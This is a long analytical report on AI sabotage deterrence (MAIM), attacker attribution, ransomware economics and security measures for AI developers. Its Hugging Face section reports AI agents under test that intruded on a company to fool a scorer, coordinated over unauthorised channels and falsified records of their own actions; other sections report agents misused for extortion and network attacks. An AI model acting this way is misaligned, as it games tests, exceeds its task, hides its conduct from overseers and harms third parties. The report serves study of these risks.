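The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Sanger reported internal American estimates that it had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but noted that other experts were sceptical. Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Production might have grown faster without the malware, but nobody can measure by how much, so the delay could be anywhere from negligible to two years.

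Even the lower of Sanger's two figures, an 18-month delay, would put a country that leads in AI by six months a year behind. But a developer that catches the sabotage quickly can restart from a checkpoint, so an attacker would need to corrupt the project for a long time or destroy equipment to cause such a delay.

Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet. It was already building a second plant inside a mountain, and it later installed better centrifuges. It accepted limits in a 2015 agreement after years of economic sanctions, but the agreement broke down. In June 2025 the United States bombed both plants. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of the preemption they have in mind. The precedent is awkward because they hope their proposal will make physical attacks unnecessary.

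### What states would have to do to keep the threat stable

Governments would have to tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja say intelligence recursion would clearly justify sabotage. Under the proposal, governments would also build AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

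Rivals would need some way to check what those data centres are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chips come from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. A server at a known location could also roughly locate future chips by timing their replies to a signal. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away, given the speed of signals in optical fibre. The method fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip and replies from elsewhere.

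Inspectors could also account for how a data centre uses its chips. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 90 per cent of them, 720,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million, but seven such data centres working together would have enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. They also say most of the technical methods need years of development.

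### Better security can weaken the deterrent

MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to rival states, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. But they also need protection from criminals and terrorists, who might steal a model or hold it to ransom. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from such groups but weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other's work.

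A laboratory could in theory stop ordinary criminals while remaining open to the best state hackers, but this would be difficult to arrange. Spies could use the leaked access keys and poorly separated networks described in earlier sections as easily as gangs could. Criminals can also buy access from brokers and learn from published attacks, so security that just keeps them out this year might not do so next year.

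If a laboratory became secure against cyberattack and covert sabotage, a rival could stop it only with missiles. Good security could therefore make an attack less likely but more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise considers deterrence promising, warns that leaving rivals with only that option would be dangerously unstable.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation. Each side has weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither can expect to gain by attacking. Under MAIM, a government would attack a rival's AI project because of what the project might become, even though the rival had not attacked anyone.

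In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective. They argue that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear threshold, visible warning, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still respond after an attack, whether its response would work, and whether it could keep control of the technology. The table sets out the main differences.

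| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to strike | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress in AI |
| Warning | Missile launches are usually visible | Research may be secret or hard to interpret |
| Effect of the strike | Devastates the attacker | Delays or ends a project |
| Chance of success | Very high | Unknown |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. They say it doesn't require attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. This is true, but a government that can't identify its attacker can't negotiate an end to the attacks, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

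### Knowing when a rival is too close

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would struggle to judge a rival's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Breakthroughs may also come too quickly for spies to report them, and there may be many laboratories at different sites to watch at once.

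A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. It might also overlook a real superintelligence project. Arnold adds that spying could provoke a conflict, because an agent who monitors a rival's research can also steal it.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 10 of 200 large projects are close to superintelligence. An intelligence agency recognises nine of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the 190 harmless ones, or 19 projects. Only nine of its 28 alarms are correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

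Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They expect inspections and regular talks to reduce it. Their point about the race is fair, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each false alarm more dangerous.

Rivals would also have no obvious point at which to attack, because a country could expand its data centres and training runs gradually, without ever taking a step big enough to justify war. Intelligence recursion is a possible threshold, but according to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years, and that inspections would let governments enforce earlier limits.

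They also argue that an unclear threshold can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since the countries capable of such an attack may have had other reasons not to try it. A vague threat is also more dangerous when the target crosses the line gradually, because the target may not notice.

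### Projects that disperse or recover

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a project could survive an attack if its developers rebuilt quickly, moved the training run elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. According to Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

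The number of sites out of action at any time is roughly the number of successful attacks per month times the repair time in months. If a project has ten data centres and needs six to stay on schedule, an attacker must keep five out of action to delay it. If a cyberattack disables a site for two months, the attacker needs five successful attacks every two months. If physical damage takes six months to repair, as it did at Amazon's Gulf sites in 2026, five successful attacks every six months are enough.

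Cyberattacks therefore have to succeed far more often, and each one gives the defender a chance to find and close the route the attackers used. Physical attacks don't have to succeed as often but are much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are still concentrated in a few very large data centres, and that hardening them would take time and money that a developer needs for research. This reply is stronger for the present than for the future, because a developer could disperse its work without much time or money if distributed training became efficient. Under the proposal, governments would keep projects vulnerable even if the technology changed, but a country that wanted to win the race would have strong reasons to refuse.

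A saboteur might not need to stop the training. Delaney (2025) suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes.

### Would the threatened country stop?

Rehman and his co-authors also argued that a government has little reason to stop its project if the worst it faces is losing that project. Stopping guarantees that loss, while continuing gives it some chance of success.

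Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first, q the chance that rivals stop the project, and X any further loss if they do, such as wasted money, destroyed equipment or a war. If stopping brings no benefit, continuing is worthwhile when:

(1 − q) × V > q × X

If X is zero, the government should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If V is 100 and X is 25, the threat works only if sabotage has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. Raising X to 100 lowers that threshold to 50 per cent. Threatening heavier damage therefore makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also makes retaliation more likely, so the target may doubt that its rival would carry out the threat.

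Stopping is more attractive if the rival stops too. Let S be the benefit of avoiding a race. Continuing is now worthwhile only if:

(1 − q) × V − q × X > S

With V at 100, X at 25 and S at 30, sabotage needs a 56 per cent chance of success to deter a rival, instead of 80 per cent. An offer of mutual restraint can therefore partly replace the threat of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods. If it refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

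A country that threatens sabotage also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The RAND critique calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as the dangers of superintelligence become clearer.

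This last reply doesn't solve the problem of escalation, because a government may sincerely believe it is acting in self-defence while its rival considers the attack unprovoked. Gradual escalation would at least allow time for talks, provided both sides recognise each step as a limited warning.

### How likely is it to work?

Delaney reduces the forecast to three claims and gives his own estimate for each, with China as the saboteur. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

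0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent

These are personal judgements, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never needs to carry one out. The second claim counts only attacks that take place and cause a delay.

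Delaney says whether MAIM would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether researchers need more time to make superintelligence safe, and how one values a future in which China and the United States share power. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is almost impossible without a long pause may accept a risk of war that others would reject.

### Alternatives proposed since 2025

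Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, including a standoff based on threats of sabotage. They rate the standoff's risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They prefer an agreement to build the means of halting dangerous AI development everywhere, and ask how a sabotage standoff might lead to one. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope to move from threats to verified agreements, so the two pairs disagree mostly about how to get there.

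Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (September 2025) collects papers on how competition between the United States and China could cause instability. Mazarr then proposed Resilient Equilibrium, which is almost the reverse of MAIM. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, and disperse and harden their own data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance.

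Mazarr acknowledges that promises alone would do little between governments that distrust each other. His plan also depends heavily on slow AI progress. If an intelligence recursion gave one country a sudden lead, well-protected data centres would make it harder for others to respond. But if he is right that progress will be slow, MAIM would risk war to prevent a sudden lead that was never likely.

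Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr reports that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI widely as about having the best model. Iran's October 2026 warning to backers of AI companies in the Gulf came closer to an open threat, but it did not depend on how close those companies were to superintelligence.

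## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: what changes when the attacker is remote and unknown

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems and could not tell who was behind it. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) that OpenAI was testing. The agents demanded no ransom, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack.

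### Nine days from break-in to identification

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The company had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know who ran the system or which model powered it. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

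OpenAI did not know the source of the intrusion either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

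OpenAI could have acted sooner. It missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. On 27 June, staff linked another alert to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Tampering with a popular model could have done far more harm, because developers who trusted Hugging Face would have downloaded the altered copy, as LiteLLM's users installed malicious code in March.

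### What the agents were after

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what models could do on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they find and exploit security flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

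Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the answer they needed to submit, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

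The two explanations overlap, since both describe cheating on a test, and in August OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver. The independent account is based on more than a thousand transcripts, but the investigators used AI tools to read most of them and described those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication. It had asked the investigators to analyze only a short period around the attack (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the missed warnings in May were outside their remit.

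### Five kinds of attacker

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, considers opportunists, insiders, criminals, activists and states as possible attackers. The Hugging Face case adds AI agents acting without orders to this list.

Activists also use ransomware, though none have appeared in the cases so far. In January 2022 a group called the Cyber Partisans said it had encrypted computers belonging to Belarus's state railway. It offered to restore them if the government released 50 political prisoners and kept Russian troops out of the country. The government does not appear to have agreed.

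| Attacker | Aim | Resources | Physical presence | Ease of attribution | Possible deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals (WhiteArmor, TeamPCP) | Money | Small teams, often with rented tools and bought access | Not needed | Gangs advertise their names but hide their members | Arrest, sanctions, victims who refuse to pay |
| States (Stuxnet, Iran's drones, China's export limits) | Delay a rival or win a concession | Spies, armed forces, control of exports | Not needed for export limits; Stuxnet probably needed someone to carry it in | Easy for open pressure, slow for covert malware | Retaliation, loss of trade |
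| Insiders (ByteDance's intern) | Often revenge | Little money, but authorised access | Often on site | Fairly easy, with few suspects | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution |
| Activists (Cyber Partisans) | Political change, publicity | Volunteers | Not needed | The group claims the attack; its members stay hidden | Arrest, loss of public sympathy |
| AI agents (OpenAI's tests) | Completing an assigned task | The computing power their developer provides | Not needed | Depends on the developer's records and honesty | Penalties for the developer |

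Remote attackers can operate from a country that will not arrest them. They can also target many victims with little extra effort, whereas ByteDance's intern could tamper only with systems his employer let him use. But remote attackers do not always hide their identity. China restricted Nexperia's exports from thousands of kilometres away and announced the restrictions because it wanted the Dutch government to respond.

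### How investigators identify an attacker

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators reach better answers with more skill, time and resources, and governments put in more effort when the political stakes are high. Rid and Buchanan distinguish how an attack worked, what kind of operation it belonged to, and who was responsible and why. On 16 July Hugging Face could say how the intrusion worked and that an AI system was running it, but not who was responsible.

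Investigators usually start with technical traces. Sophos found that members of the Aur0ra ransomware group had sometimes typed in Cyrillic by mistake, which suggests that they speak Russian (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, 2026). Such a trace narrows the field of suspects but doesn't identify an individual.

Attackers also make bigger mistakes. Malbear Labs discovered an attack on a European telecoms company because the attacker had left a working folder open to the internet, containing transcripts of more than 70 sessions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The attacker had written to the AI agent in Chinese. Malbear thought a Chinese origin was likely but did not connect the attack to a government. It did not say whether it had checked the agent's reports of stolen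 data with the victims.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes watch the attackers directly. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch agents had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and taken over a security camera in the corridor outside its office, so they could see who came and went. Such evidence can be very strong, but governments rarely publish it for fear of losing the source, so outsiders have to trust the government's account.

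Investigators can identify an attacker quickly when the party responsible comes forward. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server and might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI's records showed which models had carried it out and what they had been told to do. A criminal or a hostile government would have had no reason to share such records.

Nine days is fast compared with other cases. Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP about five months after the attack on LiteLLM, and journalists took two years to report who had made Stuxnet. LockBit had been active for more than four years when the authorities publicly named its alleged leader.

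Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its logs in hours, a job it said would normally take days. Commercial AI services blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

An attacker's use of AI can help or hinder investigators. A company that sells access to a model may have records of the customer's account and requests, as OpenAI had of its own agents. The Aur0ra group used models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot. But if an attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, on private hardware, no provider has any records.

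Tracing an agent to its developer does not explain why it misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation would have to examine the agent's training and could take weeks or months.

### False flags and hired hackers

A false flag is evidence planted to make someone else look responsible. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer networks during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware file matched earlier malware from North Korea's Lazarus group. The security company Kaspersky showed that this part was forged, because it described programming tools that the malware's authors had not used. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack in October 2020, more than two and a half years later.

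A false flag may prevent a response even if investigators see through it after a few weeks, because allies will hesitate to support sanctions against a country that might be innocent.

Governments can also hire criminals. In 2017 American prosecutors accused two Russian intelligence officers of paying hackers to break into email accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada, and his lawyers said he had not known who his customers were. Investigators who catch a hired hacker may therefore learn little about who paid him, even if he cooperates.

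AI agents may produce misleading evidence too. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, but the same technique could make an attack harder to reconstruct.

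### When the threat of punishment deters

An attacker who weighs risks against rewards will hold back only if:

a × P > G

Here, a is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, P is the attacker's loss from the punishment, and G is the gain from the attack after expenses.

For example, a gang expects to make $1 million from an attack, and regards prison and the loss of its savings as equivalent to losing $10 million. If the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, the expected penalty is:

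0.5 × $10 million = $5 million

This is five times the gain, so the gang should not attack. If the chance of punishment falls to 2 per cent, the expected penalty is $200,000 and the attack is worthwhile. Deterring the gang would then require a penalty above $50 million, which is hard to impose on people who do not have that much money. Alternatively, with the original penalty, the authorities could raise the chance of punishment above 10 per cent.

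An attacker who has been identified may still go unpunished. If investigators identify half of all attackers but only one in 25 of those faces punishment, because the rest live in countries that won't extradite them, then *a* is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 per cent. Identifying every attacker would raise it only to 4 per cent.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- An attacker responds to the risk it perceives, which may be very different from the real one. Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a harsher sentence does.
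- The risk accumulates. A gang that faces a 2 per cent chance of punishment in each attack has about a 64 per cent chance of being punished at least once in 50 attacks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But if each attack brings in $1 million, it may still think the risk is worth taking.
- Punishing the wrong party weakens deterrence, because a country that expects to take the blame anyway has less reason to hold back.
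- Some attackers want to be known, or believe in their cause so strongly that prison does not put them off.

The formula also assumes that somebody decides to attack, but no human decided to attack Hugging Face. Some agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. A court can't fine or imprison an agent, so a penalty can work only by making the agent's developer more careful.

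American states have begun to try this. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and that it obstructed the state's inquiry. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory faced the same problem. No court has tested the allegations, and not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks.

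California wants $2,500 for each violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is about the value of the free AI computing that METR and Redwood's investigators used to study the attack. A court could count many violations in one incident, which would raise the total. But the court order California is seeking, or a delay to OpenAI's next model, would probably cost the company more than the fines. OpenAI has already postponed some of its largest training runs because of the incident.

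### Why anonymity makes threats less believable

An unknown attacker is hard to punish, but also hard to bargain with. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes you won't shoot if they stop.

An attacker can prove that it is able to do harm by doing some. Proving that it will stop is much harder for a stranger, because the victim cannot sue it, retaliate against it or warn others about it if it breaks its word. Schelling described the same problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), but with the victim making the promise. A kidnapper might want to free his prisoner but fear that the prisoner will go to the police, and nothing would hold the prisoner to a promise not to. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to a crime of his own, so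 that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. A ransomware gang cannot easily give its victim similar leverage, because revealing its members' names would invite arrest.

Anonymity also lets other people claim an attack. In November 2026 a new group called n0n said it had stolen data from a bank and two credit card companies, and gave them 48 hours to respond. The bank denied the claim and blamed its outage that week on a software bug, according to the National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents*. n0n published some data, and one card company said the theft included no payment card data. Stolen files are better proof of an attack than an outage, which is easy to claim falsely because customers can see that a bank's services are down but not why.

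Making a demand also puts an anonymous attacker at risk of being identified. If OpenAI's agents had belonged to a foreign government that wanted Hugging Face to remove certain models, its demand would have given investigators a lead.

### Criminal brands, and the damage to LockBit's

Ransomware gangs deal with this problem by attacking under the same name for years, while their members stay anonymous. Victims and their negotiators can then find out whether a gang's decryption keys worked in earlier attacks and whether it published data after being paid. A gang that expects to attack again has a financial reason to keep its promises. If it expects to earn $10 million from future victims, and breaking one promise would cut that by a fifth, it loses $2 million by cheating.

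But a reputation protects victims only against cheating that others would discover, and LockBit secretly kept its copies of victims' files.

A reputation also loses its value when a gang plans to close. In March 2024 the gang ALPHV apparently received $22 million after an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. It kept the share it owed the affiliate who had carried out the attack, posted a fake notice that police had seized its website, and disappeared. The affiliate said he still had the data, and another gang soon used it to demand more money.

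Police set out to damage LockBit's reputation. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces took over its leak site and used it to publish information about the gang, with countdowns like those LockBit had used against its victims. Affiliates who logged in found a message saying the police had their details. In May the authorities named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the gang's leader. He has not stood trial, but Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. This meant that a company that paid LockBit risked breaking the law.

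The National Crime Agency said LockBit's active affiliates fell from 194 to 69. Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit dropped by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024. LockBit had a new leak site within a week, but the agency found that it was padding its list of victims with earlier ones. The operation did not end LockBit, which released a new version of its software in 2025.

Affiliates can move to another gang, and a gang can change its name to escape a bad reputation or sanctions. But a renamed gang loses any record it had of keeping promises. Police can therefore reduce a gang's income without arresting its members, by giving victims and affiliates a reason to distrust it.

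### What AI changes for extortionists

In August 2025 Anthropic described one person who had used Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The AI searched for vulnerable networks, helped to break into them, chose which files to copy and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom. It also wrote the ransom notes, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The attacker threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt anything.

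Anthropic concluded that AI had let one person do work that would once have needed a team. Anthropic could see how the attacker used Claude, as few others could. But it did not name the victims or say how many had paid, and nobody has independently checked its account. The case also doesn't establish that a beginner could do the same, since the attacker may have been an experienced criminal who used AI to work faster.

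Later cases give some independent support. In the Aur0ra attacks, people broke in and launched the ransomware, while AI agents explored the victims' networks and collected passwords with little guidance. Three of the organisations where agents gained the highest level of access later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. In September 2026 the ransomware group 3AM encrypted 37 machines in a network of British schools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics* (2026). The security company Bitdefender inferred that an AI model had written some of the commands, because a complete rewrite arrived as quickly as a small correction. The timing is reasonable evidence, though a person with ready-made commands could produce a similar pattern.

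Government-backed sources provide similar evidence. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks, though most of that evidence came from AI companies. Switzerland has since confirmed five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure.

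The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do on their own. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The model did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

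The result doesn't establish that the model could take over a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. OpenAI argued in July that the Hugging Face intrusion had shown such abilities in the real world. That is partly right, because Hugging Face was a real company with security staff. But OpenAI's agents had much more computing power than an ordinary gang could afford, and Hugging Face still detected them. The agents also relied heavily on stolen credentials, a familiar method. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, rather than its techniques.

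Cheaper labour weakens deterrence even if attribution stays the same. Suppose a gang expects $500,000 in ransom from an attack and must spend $400,000 on skilled people, leaving a gain of $100,000. With a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the labour cost to $100,000, the gain rises to $400,000, and the attack becomes worthwhile because the gain now exceeds the expected penalty.

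AI doesn't give a new gang a reputation for keeping its promises, however. If cheap tools let hundreds of unknown groups start extorting companies, each victim will have less reason to trust its attacker, and more companies may refuse to pay.

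## Defences and resilience measures, tested against the cases

A company can try to keep attackers out, limit how far they spread, restore service quickly, arrange to replace a lost supplier or make attacks less profitable. The table applies such measures to the cases in earlier sections. The verdicts are judgements based on what victims and investigators have published, and on the assumption that each measure was working when the attack came.

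| Measure | Case | Would it have changed the outcome? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning new machines | TSMC, 2018 | Very probably | The worm was 15 months old, so a scan should have found it |
| Separate networks | TSMC, 2018 | Yes, in large part | The worm would have stopped fewer tools |
| Separate networks | CloudNordic | Probably | The attackers reached everything through one management network |
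| Offline backup | CloudNordic | Yes | Customers would have lost days of service, not their data |
| Offline backup | Foxconn, November 2026 | No | The attackers stole data and encrypted nothing |
| Rehearsed recovery | MKS Instruments | Probably shorter | Recovery took weeks, but MKS has not said what slowed it |
| Copy in a distant region | Amazon's Gulf sites | Yes, for data | Europe was out of the drones' range |
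| Physical hardening | Amazon's Gulf sites | Uncertain | It might have saved cooling and power, but perhaps not from a direct hit |
| A month's extra parts | Applied Materials, 2023 | Probably, in large part | The stock would have covered most of the supplier's outage |
| Second supplier | Honda, 2025 | Only if already approved | Testing a new chip takes longer than Honda's stocks lasted |
| One-day wait before updates | Mercor | Yes | The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for 40 minutes |
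| Second person approves code | ByteDance | Unclear | The intern may have been able to change files directly |
| Stopping tests after an alert | Hugging Face | Probably | OpenAI had an alert from the same kind of test two weeks earlier |
| Ban on ransom payments | CloudNordic | No | The company refused to pay anyway |

### Keeping attackers out

Many of the intruders used a stolen password or access key. A second login check makes a stolen password less useful. If LiteLLM's keys had expired after a day, the one exposed in May 2026 would have been useless to the attacker who used it in October. But programs that rely on such short-lived keys must constantly request new ones from a central service, and if that service fails, they all stop working.

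Physical protection is harder to buy, since a data centre's owner usually can't operate air defences. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around large electrical transformers to protect them from Shahed-type drones. A data centre could shield its transformers, generators and cooling equipment the same way, because they are compact and slow to replace. Protecting the roof of a server hall would cost far more.

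### RAND's security levels and what they leave out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for AI developers, drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts. Several developers had by then promised to increase their security as their models became more dangerous, but had not specified the measures. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes all the measures from lower levels.

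| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Second login checks, backup tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Keeping weights on a few monitored servers, rapid incident response |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, checks on suppliers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
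| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, the top security level. A later proposal, written by some of the same people and published by the American think tank IFP, called for a national effort to get there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research secrets and lists 44 ways to obtain them. These secrets are harder to protect because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

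RAND's 2024 security levels deal only with the theft or copying of model weights. RAND acknowledged that protecting a model from tampering and keeping it available also matter, but left both outside the report. Many of the measures also help against sabotage. A thief and a saboteur may use the same stolen password, and the SL3 practice of comparing machines with a clean reference copy can reveal malicious changes. Requiring approval from several people might also stop an insider. But RAND's measures cover work on large trained models, not research on smaller ones, so they might not have applied to the project that ByteDance's intern disrupted.

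Other measures, such as limits on outbound bandwidth, work only against theft. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets only one megabit a second leave the building. Copying the weights out would take about three months, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit would not stop an attacker from sending a command to delete the weights, which takes only a moment.

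At the higher security levels, protection against theft can make an outage worse. Keeping weights in few places leaves fewer copies to recover from after a fire or an attack. SL5 rules out any backup method of recovering an encryption key, so a developer that lost the key would also lose any data that only that key could decrypt. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability, so engineers could not, for example, connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix an urgent fault.

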